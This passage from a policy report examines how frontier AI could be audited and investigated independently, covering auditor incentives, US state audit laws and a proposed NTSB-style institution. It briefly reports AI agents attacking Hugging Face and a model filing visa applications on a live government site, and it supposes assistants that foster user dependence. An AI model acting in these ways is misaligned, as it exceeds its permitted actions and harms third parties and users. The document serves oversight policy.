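The AI Office relies on outside experts too. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with model testing, and its scientific panel advised it to question OpenAI and Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, sits on both that panel and UK AISI's advisory board. Anyone the Commission appoints to evaluate a model will probably come from the same small field, where many people have worked for or with the companies.

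Uuk also summarises an open letter by three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including claims about evaluation results and how much compute a company has used. This is a real weakness, because a legal right to look inside a model is of little use without people who can interpret what they find.

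The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An OpenAI engineer who isn't on Apollo's approved list could use it to raise a concern without going through her employer. She would still have to trust the AI Office to protect her identity.

### From safety to security

UK AISI and CAISI both began as AI Safety Institutes. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in 2025. In June of that year, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI a mandate more focused on national security and foreign AI, according to IFP. The international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

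In Britain, AISI's work has changed less than its new name suggests. It still studies how AI influences people and how society can adapt to it. It has investigated whether chatbots misinform voters and whether they say they are AI when asked. With the government's Future of Work Unit, it ran a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. This research goes well beyond hacking and weapons, though none of it follows users or workers for years.

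CAISI's remit is narrower. IFP wants it to answer questions about bioweapons, hidden flaws in foreign models and how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration's emphasis on national security and secrecy overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

A security body has good reasons to specialise. Governments have classified knowledge about weapons and secure places to run dangerous tests, and universities mostly lack both. A centre with $15 million also can't study everything.

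Universities can study social effects instead, but they need usage records, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI can make a company provide. The AI Office's powers cover a wider range of harms, including manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so it might one day investigate how a chatbot affects its users' wellbeing. Job losses are harder to fit within those powers. A focus on security also gives officials more reasons to keep their findings secret, so the public may learn less even when the testing is good.

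### Who designs a test and who runs it

An institute may also depend on other institutes. Adan and colleagues developed a framework to analyse this, called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence). It divides power over an evaluation into two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the compute, data, funding and model access that the test needs. The framework also covers the conditions attached to those resources (access), whether the evaluation is good enough for its purpose (adequacy), and how independent the evaluators are.

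Combining the two kinds of authority gives four situations:

| Designs the test? | Controls or runs the infrastructure? | Name in the framework | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or partly | Constrained independence | Sunbird AI, testing speech recognition in Uganda |
| Yes | No | Dependent innovation | AfroBench, a benchmark of 64 African languages |
| No | Yes | Execution without design | EU AI Office in an international joint test |
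| No or partly | No | Extractive collaboration | Kenya's institute in the same test |

Adan and colleagues first applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects dating from between November 2022 and December 2025. They coded only two as highly independent, and neither needed much computing power. Sunbird AI used about 20 hours on high-end chips, which would cost around $50 at $2.50 an hour. SAfriSenti analysed the sentiment of tweets in five Southern African languages using university computers and some paid cloud services.

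A study of fetal ultrasound scans shows that cheap hardware is not enough to evaluate AI independently. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but a team in Barcelona designed the model and did all the analysis, on a single ordinary graphics card. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

These cases are less informative about frontier models, because neither of the two highly independent projects had to test a closed one. Uhura, a benchmark that tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, was only partly independent because the companies could withdraw access. Any evaluator of a closed model, including UK AISI with its much larger budget, would face the same problem.

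Adan and colleagues then coded the roles of ten institutes in the three joint tests that the international network had published by October 2026. The table counts only exercises in which an institute had a recorded role:

| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
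| Australia | None of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | None of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | None of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | None of 2 | 1 of 2 | None of 2 |
| Kenya | None of 2 | None of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | None of 2 | None of 2 | None of 2 |

Institutes that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in all eight cases, while those with another recorded role did so in only five of fourteen. National wealth doesn't fully explain the difference, because Canada, a wealthy country, never ran a model. The companies' refusal to share closed models doesn't explain it well either, because the first exercise used an open-weight model from Meta, and the main language tests in the second used open-weight models from Mistral and Google.

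The division of work may simply have been convenient. One institute can run a test in ten languages more consistently than ten institutes can, and Canada may have chosen to concentrate on translation and analysis. The published reports don't show whether this was the reason, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

But leaving the tools to the leading institutes may make the results less reliable. In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. They tended to be least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could spot the errors in Kiswahili, but the leading institutes controlled the scoring. India had no institute in the exercise. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show whether the division of work caused the errors.

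They recommend that each participant lead at least one part of a joint test, receive model access and compute directly, and keep the right to reuse the tools it helped build. Both Kenya and the EU AI Office would benefit from this. The Office has the strongest legal powers of any institute in the table, but no recorded part in designing the three tests. The last test dates from July 2025, a year before the Office's enforcement powers began, so the Office may have gained experience since. If it evaluates a company's model under Article 92, it will have to decide what to test and how to score the results, or appoint experts who can.

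## Could private auditors be made independent by changing who chooses and pays them?

The EU AI Office can choose outside experts to evaluate a model under Article 92, but in most private audits the company being audited chooses the auditor and often pays them. Several groups have proposed ways to change this without waiting for governments to build large testing bodies.

### The case for private auditors

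Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for private auditing by a mix of for-profit and nonprofit organizations, so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. CAISI's small budget and lack of a permanent leader are reasons someone might want an alternative, but UK AISI shows that a government can recruit skilled testers when it pays for them.

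Private auditors who work with several developers can compare them and carry good practices from one to another. An audit that everyone can rely on also saves each hospital or bank from checking a model itself. And it helps careful developers prove that they are careful, because without audits a careless company can make the same safety claims at lower cost.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards against companies choosing lenient auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. People moving between companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. Policymakers would also set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of US listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the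 government would have the final say on its standards.

Shopping for an auditor can do a lot of damage even if most auditors are strict. If each auditor independently has a 20% chance of clearing a model that should fail, a company that can sound out five auditors and hire the most lenient has a 67% chance of getting that model cleared.

The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to do the audits, though not every author endorses every claim. Even so, the paper calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

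### The company hires its own auditor

In the simplest design, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Apollo Research defends this as a temporary arrangement. The design needs no new law or institution, and a company may be more open with an auditor it has chosen.

A strict auditor may not get another contract from the same company. Koivula and Tlaie suggest making companies change assessors after a set period, as companies listed in the United Kingdom must do with their financial auditors. If an auditor knows that her contract will end after, say, five years whatever she reports, she has less reason to please the client in the final year. But she may still want work from the client's competitors, who can see how strict she was. In a field with so few qualified organisations, rotation could also mean replacing a team that understands a company's systems with one that has to learn them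 from the beginning.

### Companies pay into a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie prefer a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute a small share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. They estimated in 2025 that each of the top companies would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, roughly what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and philanthropists could add money.

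Five companies paying those amounts would raise between $50 million and $250 million a year. UK AISI's budget of about $88 million falls within that range, so the fund could support serious work.

The fund's main weakness is that companies could leave. If one company contributed $50 million and four others $10 million each, the fund's managers would know that losing the largest contributor would take away more than half of their budget. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. They also want industry to help write the list of approved test methods, which would give companies some influence over the tests even if they couldn't choose the testers.

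Still, an assessor paid by the fund would not lose her income because one company disliked her report. Koivula and Tlaie would add a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund would struggle to impose them on its own donors, so the plan would work much better if a law made contributions compulsory.

### A regulator charges the companies and assigns the auditor

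If contributions were compulsory, a regulator could collect the money and assign the auditors itself. The Gujarat experiment tested a similar arrangement, and J-PAL's support for adapting the experiment's reforms to other audit markets comes closest to a full argument for this design.

A regulator's power to assign auditors is only useful if the regulator is competent and reasonably free from political pressure. Officials who don't understand evaluations might choose weak auditors or approve questions that are unlikely to expose problems. The pool of auditors is also small, and few may remain once the regulator has ruled out everyone who owns shares in a company, worked there recently or has a current contract with it.

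The best reply is that choosing and checking auditors takes fewer experts than doing the audits. METR's recent study at Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks. If repeating a fifth of that work took a fifth of the time, it would take about nine person-weeks. Rechecking one such study at each of five companies would take about 44, or roughly one expert working full time for a year. The real number would be higher, because a second team would first have to learn each company's systems and records.

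### The state licenses competing verifiers

Licensing private auditors is popular with American legislators. The state would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which would compete to certify developers. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision. Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that agencies understand AI less than developers do, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. They say verifiers work closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to keep improving.

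The institute objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. This is a serious problem for the argument from competition, because competition gives customers more of what they want, and here the customers are the developers. A verifier could win business by making its tests easier to pass as well as by devising better ones.

The risk of losing its licence, and therefore its whole business, over one bad certificate could deter a verifier only if the state were able to notice the bad certificate, and the design is based on the premise that the state lacks expertise. An auditor of auditors could help if it repeated some of the verifiers' tests instead of only reading their paperwork, but licensing would then need much of the same public expertise as a regulator that assigned auditors.

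### Insurers put their own money at risk

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. A developer would choose an insurer and pay a premium, and the insurer would use part of the premium to assess the risk, with its own staff or hired experts. A lenient insurer might attract customers with low premiums, but it would lose money when claims came in. None of the other designs gives the assessor such a direct financial reason to be accurate.

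Koivula and Tlaie point to a German precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. It grew into the inspection organisations now known as TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI is harder to insure because its risks could be global, and think insurers' incentives will only work if strong liability laws make developers pay for harm. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have excluded AI harms altogether.

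A lack of past losses makes it hard to set a premium. Suppose five developers went ten years without a catastrophe. By the 3/*n* rule, those 50 company-years would rule out only yearly rates above about 6%. The record would be consistent with a rate of 0.1%, at which a fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $1 million a year, and with a rate of 5%, at which it would be $50 million.

An insurer also has little reason to care about losses beyond the limit of its policy. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000 would save the public an expected $10 million a year. But an insurer whose policy stops at $1 billion would expect to save only $100,000 a year, so it wouldn't insist on the safeguard.

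These problems are smallest for frequent, moderate losses, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems. Insurers could learn from those quickly, and better security against them might also prevent some worse accidents. For rare catastrophes, compulsory insurance would need very high limits or a government guarantee. A guarantee would return much of the loss to the public and weaken the insurer's incentive, which is the reason for involving insurers.

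### What legislators and companies have adopted

The new laws and commitments leave the choice of auditor with the company. The last row of the table is a proposal.

| Law or commitment | Must the company have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The company | The company |
| California SB 813 | No | The company, which can use a state-designated verifier | The company may pay market rates |
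| California AB 1405 | No, but from 2029 auditors who check compliance with state law must register | The company, from the register | The company may pay a reasonable fee |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The company | Presumably the company |
| White House accord | Only by voluntary pledge | The company | Not given |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, for the largest developers | The company, from licensed verifiers | Typically the company |

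#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, any frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company can require them to be read on its premises and forbid note-taking.

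The law doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture's billion-dollar project with Anthropic would disqualify the firm. The audit provisions also don't require rotation, cooling-off periods or state approval of the auditor. In May the Republican leader in the state senate, John Curran, complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then tightened the rules on who qualifies, and the auditor now needs experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, still argue that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist, and note that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it.

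The audit required by the Illinois Act covers only section 10, which deals mainly with the company's published safety framework and its reports on catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, so an auditor wouldn't have to check whether the company had met that duty. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the company's obligations under the Act.

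But section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could ask whether Anthropic had good grounds for rating its misalignment risk as low. Because the law allows honest and reasonable mistakes, she would be judging whether the company made the statement reasonably and in good faith. This is still a stronger check than a review the company can refuse to commission.

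The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and it must explain its redactions where it safely can. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that state officials have no explicit right to the unredacted report. But the law exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes have one. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years, which would at least preserve it for a later court case.

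A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. If a thorough audit cost $10 million, the low end of Koivula and Tlaie's range for company contributions, a developer would save money by skipping the audit and paying the penalty. Bad publicity might deter developers more than the penalty would.

Illinois has already adopted one element of the regulator-led design. According to Levi and colleagues, the state can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. The fees now fund only the officials, and auditors still depend on the companies. A later amendment could also use the fees to pay auditors assigned by the state.

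#### California

California has chosen a weak form of licensing. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The framework is voluntary (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), so no company has to use an IVO.

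According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model that hurt someone had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. This would have made a lenient certificate very valuable to a developer. The Institute for Law and AI wrote that the bill had failed, but the governor signed a version without the presumption on 9 September 2026. An audit that follows the state's standards is now relevant evidence in court but not conclusive. Connecticut, by contrast, has created a pilot in which certification by one of up to five approved verifiers will help a company in court without fully protecting it.

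The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who checks an AI company's compliance with California law must register with the state, and members of the public can report misconduct. An auditor can't assess her own earlier work, and her report must disclose important gaps in the evidence or access she received. The rule on gaps may be the most useful in practice, because it keeps a company from implying that the auditor saw everything.

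An auditing firm also can't assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Brundage and colleagues wanted cooling-off periods both before and after an audit. Without the second, a company can reward an auditor with a job for a favourable report.

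California doesn't yet require frontier developers to be audited, though. When DLA Piper compared the laws in July, Illinois was the only state whose AI law required an audit.

#### Europe and Washington

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Code as a sign that regulators value outside assessment, because it specifies when a signatory must have one. The signatory appoints the evaluators, and doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic in such a small field, but it means that a shortage of evaluators can reduce how much outside assessment the Code requires.

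The White House accord of September 2026 is less demanding, with a general pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. It may have encouraged OpenAI's November agreements, but OpenAI still chose the four assessors.

The FRONTIER Act, a stronger proposal introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers and report to federal overseers. The audits would be compulsory, but the Institute for Law and AI's objection would still apply because the developers would choose which verifiers to hire.

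### Questions nobody made a claim about

In Illinois, the law sets what an auditor examines, even if she is well paid and the company didn't choose her. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This excludes small harms spread across many people, such as a chatbot making a million people slightly lonelier, however reliable the evidence.

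Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits, which would cover addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, and would let auditors adjust the scope as problems emerged. But an audit still needs a claim or a standard to check against. If a company had said nothing about its model's effect on translators' incomes, and no law or industry standard mentioned them, the auditor would have nothing to compare that effect with.

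Insurers have some reason to look beyond a company's claims, because a harm nobody has mentioned can still lead to an expensive lawsuit. An insurer might well study whether chatbots contribute to suicides, but it has no such reason to study how they affect translators, who generally can't sue a company for competing with them.

A common fund or a regulator could pay someone to study translators anyway, but the funding wouldn't give her a right to the company's usage records. Even Illinois, which gives auditors a legal right to see internal material, limits that right to what they need to check compliance with section 10.

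## What would a public institution need to investigate on its own authority?

An auditor in Illinois can demand internal records, but only to check duties the law already lists. Suppose instead that a country had a public institution that could choose its own questions. Doctors tell it that some patients with depression can't cut down their use of a popular AI assistant, and that several got worse after the company released a new version in March. The institution's lead investigator wants to know whether the assistant worsens dependence in vulnerable users.

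She first defines a dependent user as someone who keeps using the assistant although it harms their sleep, work or relationships, and who has tried and failed to use it less. She defines a vulnerable user as someone who has had treatment for depression or anxiety in the past two years. She publishes both definitions before she sees any data, so that nobody can accuse her of choosing the ones that gave the most striking result.

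### Opening the case

Most current proposals would have investigators wait for an incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they would let it open investigations only "upon clear triggers" and limit each one to the incident that prompted it. Senator Ed Markey's proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would examine major cyber incidents, near misses and systemic security weaknesses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

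Her case fits neither proposal well, because dependence grows over months and there is no single day when a company would have to report it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that was easier to report, in which an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic could count the applications, and it told the government. The White House's new task force on AI has since told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but that instruction is unlikely to lead them to report on depressed users.

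Congress has charged the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every civil aviation accident, and NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) also lists the power to conduct special studies of safety problems. An AI institution would need both powers. Without special studies, it would miss the harms that develop slowly, which companies have the least reason to examine. To prevent broad searches for wrongdoing without a clear basis, its board could vote on each study and publish its reasons.

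### Keeping the records and getting hold of them

Suppose the company deletes detailed usage records after 90 days. By the time the doctors have noticed a pattern and the investigator has opened her case in July, the records from March are gone. An order to preserve evidence would save only what is left, so she also needs a standing rule on what developers must keep. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends such a rule for incidents.

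For her case, the rule would have to cover which users had which version and when, how often and how long they used it, and the results of the company's own experiments. It would also have to cover a working copy of each released version, with the instructions and software around it. The rule could leave out the text of conversations, because users who delete them reasonably expect them to disappear, and times and version labels would be enough for her main comparison.

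Next she has to make the company hand over the records. The U.S. Code lets the NTSB hold hearings, administer oaths, and subpoena witnesses and evidence. With the same power, she could obtain the company's internal studies of dependence, including any it stopped. When US lawmakers debated giving cyber investigators subpoena power in 2024, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council told them the power is useful where someone may have profits to protect, according to The Washington Times (2024).

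A subpoena to the company wouldn't get her anyone's medical records. She needs a law that lets a statistical office link those records to the usage records. If the company released the March version in stages, she can then compare relapses among people who received it early and people who received it late.

### Running the tests

She can begin with simulated users. Suppose her team writes 500 profiles of vulnerable people and, for each profile, holds 20 conversations with the old version and 20 with the March version. At 100,000 tokens per conversation, that makes 2 billion tokens, which would cost $20,000 at $10 per million. The team looks for conversations in which the assistant discourages the user from seeing friends or coaxes them to stay when they say goodbye.

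If she runs the test through the company's servers, the company can watch it and may recognise it. She needs her own compute and a copy of the model, or a secure site where the company's model runs and only her team sees the prompts. She also has to control the procedure, as the NTSB does in its investigations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Priority of NTSB investigations*, the NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence.

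Simulated users can't become dependent, so she still needs a trial with people. The best design is a blind trial of a less flattering version of the assistant, which only the company can run. She couldn't use a subpoena to require the trial, because a subpoena only covers evidence that already exists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to run further studies after a drug is on sale, and an AI institution would need a similar power. An ethics committee would have to approve the trial, but it could do so more easily because the trial removes a suspected cause of harm instead of adding one.

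### Interviewing staff

The records may show that the company changed its training in February, but not why. To find out, the investigator has to talk to the people who made the change, under oath if necessary. She also needs a channel for employees who want to come forward before she has heard of them. Unlike Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, a public channel would have to let any employee talk without the company's knowledge. It would also need a ban on retaliation and a clause that overrides confidentiality agreements. If the company's lawyer attends every interview, an engineer is in effect talking in front of her employer, so witnesses should be able to bring their own lawyers.

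The interviewer has to understand the answers. If an engineer mentions that her team relaxed a penalty on long replies, an interviewer who has never trained a model may not think to ask whether this also rewarded longer conversations. The institution therefore has to pay enough to recruit people from the companies. It also needs cooling-off rules that keep anyone who worked on the assistant off the case and bar anyone who handles the case from joining the company for a year afterwards.

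Such rules make the job less attractive, but the institution could pay people during the wait. If 15% of 150 staff left each year and each received half of a $195,200 salary for 12 months, this would cost about $2.2 million a year.

### Settling disputes over secrecy

If a company rewarded its assistant for long conversations and calls the reward a trade secret, the voluntary agreements of 2026 allow it to redact an assessor's finding about the reward. The assessor can object to the redaction.

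The NTSB makes the final decision in a dispute like this. Under the U.S. Code, it can publish information related to a trade secret to protect health and safety, after notifying the owner and hearing its comments in writing or in a closed session. It can skip the notice and comments if the delay would be harmful. The same rule now covers other confidential information. The NTSB must still publish in a way designed to preserve confidentiality, so the investigator might report that the company rewarded long conversations but leave out the formula.

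Users' conversations need stricter treatment. The NTSB can't release cockpit recordings and can release only the parts of a transcript it considers relevant. Even a short extract from a chat about depression could identify someone, so the report should probably contain no real conversations.

### Publishing, and what happens next

The right to publish doesn't guarantee change. The NTSB can't regulate or start enforcement action. Since 2008 it has recommended equipment that lets pilots see exactly where nearby aircraft are. In January 2025, a collision near Washington killed 67 people. A year later the NTSB made 50 recommendations, and the following month Congress was still arguing over whether to require the equipment, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). An AI company could ignore a report on dependence just as easily unless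 the law made it respond. GovAI wants developers to be required to draw up plans for fixing failures, and wants someone to check that they carry them out.

The dependence case would probably take more than two years, with about eight months for records, tests and interviews, a year for the trial, and six months for analysis and disputes, so it would run through three annual budgets. If legislators had a 15% chance of cutting the money each year, the chance of at least one interruption would be 39%. Multi-year funding would reduce that risk, and UK AISI already counts "long-term resourcing commitments" among its resources.

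The table sets the requirements from this case beside the NTSB's powers and Markey's proposal.

| Requirement | NTSB | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Sets its own agenda | All civil aviation accidents, plus special studies | Cybersecurity only |
| Compels evidence | Subpoenas, hearings, oaths | Subpoenas |
| Protects people who come forward | Keeps some voluntary safety information secret | Anonymised reports of near misses |
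| Controls its own tests | Yes, with its own laboratories | Not given |
| Can compete on pay | About $241,000 per person in pay and benefits | Not given |
| Has multi-year funding | No, yearly appropriations | Not given |
| Decides what to publish | Yes, after hearing the company | Must report publicly; redaction rules not given |

### Using the industry's experts without handing over the case

No public body will know a company's product as well as the engineers who built it. The NTSB leads or supports more than 1,300 new domestic investigations a year with fewer than 450 staff, so it brings manufacturers and operators into an investigation as "parties" and uses their specialists. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), parties must follow the NTSB's instructions and can lose their place if they don't. The form they sign also bars lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers.

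This would suit the dependence case, where the company's engineers could explain what each field in the usage logs means. But it would also let them see the evidence early and give them a chance to steer attention towards the patients' existing illnesses. The investigator could invite clinicians with no ties to the company to take part on equal terms.

Drug regulators instead rely on companies to run the trials of their own drugs, and the regulators' staff check the design and the data. This takes many specialists. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* and found that technical specialists make up more than 70% of the FDA's auditing teams. The trial of a less flattering assistant could work the same way. The AI company would run it to a plan the institution had approved, and the institution would analyse the raw data itself.

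Drug companies also pay much of the cost, through fees the FDA has charged since 1992. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates with the industry. A company can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator, so the FDA has less reason to please any one company than a private auditor does. But the negotiations give the industry as a whole some influence over the agency's priorities.

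An AI institution could avoid that problem if the law fixed the fees and gave companies no say in how the institution spent them. Five companies sharing a budget of $98.5 million equally would pay $19.7 million each, within the range Koivula and Tlaie suggested for their common fund.

### An illustrative budget

That $98.5 million comes from four assumptions about an institution that also tests models for other risks:

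| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost | Cost after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 150 people at $350,000 | $52.5m | $69.7m |
| Tests | 120 suites at $200,000 | $24m | $10.4m to $24m |
| Outcome trials | 4 at $3 million | $12m | $12m |
| Secure facilities | One site | $10m | $8.8m |
| Total | | $98.5m | $100.9m to $114.5m |

The figure of $350,000 per person matches IFP's estimate for CAISI and seems reasonable for most of the staff. The NTSB's whole budget comes to about $326,000 per employee. The $45 million request for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent adviser on nuclear weapons sites, works out at $375,000 for each of 120 staff (ExchangeMonitor, *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB*, 2026).

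But it is too low for people who could work at a frontier company. Paying 60 of the 150 people at the middle of METR's salary range would add about $12 million. IFP's 10% allowance for other overheads would add another $5.3 million.

Testing is the least certain cost. Under IFP's allowances for compute and contractors, an institution of this size would get $10.4 million. But a single thorough search for rare behaviour can cost $12 million, so the original $24 million is probably closer to what the institution needs. Some of this spending would fall over time, because IFP expects most of the engineering work on new test suites to come early. A suite can last for years before it needs a major update.

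The $3 million for each outcome trial is a guess. The wellbeing trial described earlier would need 15,700 volunteers, allowing for dropouts and people who don't follow instructions. At $100 each, that would cost about $1.6 million. The rest of the $3 million would pay for clinicians, screening and follow-up.

The NTSB provides a rough guide to the cost of facilities. It expects to spend $11.5 million on government rent in 2027 and has asked for $42 million to move its headquarters, including its laboratories. Scaled to an institution of 150 people, with the cost of the move spread over ten years, these figures come to $5.3 million a year. Ten sets of 16 chips, each set able to hold a model with a trillion parameters, would add $3.5 million. If the institution had to pay for the building work upfront rather than over ten years, its first year would cost nearly $13 million more.

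So the staff budget is too low, but the total is the right order of magnitude. At $98.5 million, the institution would cost slightly more than UK AISI and about two-thirds as much as the NTSB.

A staff of 150 may still be too small. Stein and colleagues suggest that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of auditing staff, although they call their estimates rough and scaled them to the size of the US industry in 2024. They also assume that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. If there is one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, as IFP assumes, 150 people could handle about eleven investigations at a time with a dozen auditors on each. To stretch its staff, the institution could follow Stein and colleagues' advice to keep the most sensitive tests in public hands and leave routine audits of company procedures to private auditors under public oversight.

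The budget also leaves out large searches of company records. At more than $500,000 a day, a search like OpenAI's for misbehaving agents would use up $98.5 million within 197 days. The institution would need the power to make companies search their own records and pay for the work, with public investigators setting the search terms and checking samples.

### Could politicians control it?

A government that dislikes a finding can replace the people who made it, so an investigative body's independence depends heavily on who appoints its members. A July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would put an AI risk board inside CAISI's parent institute, with members chosen by the heads of government bodies. Markey's bill would have the president nominate five members and the Senate confirm them, as SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports. The NTSB's members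 go through the same process, and by law no more than three of the five can belong to one party.

The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress separated the two in 1974. The separation seems to have helped. The NTSB can assess other transport agencies, and its chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly called the House's aviation bill "watered-down."

It isn't fully protected, though. Departures and a federal hiring freeze reduced its staff from 445 in 2024 to 416 in September 2025, though its legal powers didn't change. Fees fixed by law would give an AI institution steadier funding, but they wouldn't stop a president from freezing its hiring or leaving seats on its board empty.

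### Would it leak secrets?

Every outsider with access adds some risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven dangers, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the job ends. The work was supported by Google and considered private evaluators, not government regulators, but a public body would face much the same dangers. A public body that held copies of several companies' models would be an especially attractive target.

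Some of this risk exists anyway, because people can extract training data and copy some of a model's abilities through ordinary customer access, as Goyal and colleagues note. The institution could reduce the rest by leaving each model on the company's premises, in a room that the institution's staff control, and by ending access when the case closes.

In the dependence case, the most dangerous leak would be of the linked health and usage records, so the investigator should analyse them inside the statistical office and take out only tables of results.

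### Is it too slow?

Companies release new models every few months, so by the time the dependence report appeared, the company would have replaced the March version several times. A report on that version alone would be of little use, but a finding that rewarding long conversations worsens dependence would still matter, because the company could train later versions the same way. The investigator could also publish interim facts, such as the results with simulated users, within the first year.

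A public institution's slowness is a disadvantage after a break-in, when other companies need to know within days how it happened. METR's team published its findings on the Hugging Face attack about four weeks after starting work. A public institution could hire such a team to answer the urgent questions and use its own powers to investigate those the company had ruled out.

### Would it duplicate other investigations?

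A single attack could have led the new institution, the EU AI Office and several state attorneys general to investigate OpenAI. The NTSB's rules give its investigations priority over those of other federal agencies, except where the case may involve a crime, and give it the first right to evidence and witnesses. The U.S. Code lets the other agencies keep their own powers to investigate. Similar rules could spare an engineer from giving the same interview to three federal agencies, though they wouldn't bind European regulators.

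Paying a second body to repeat a sample of the tests is worthwhile, because rechecking was part of the reform that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

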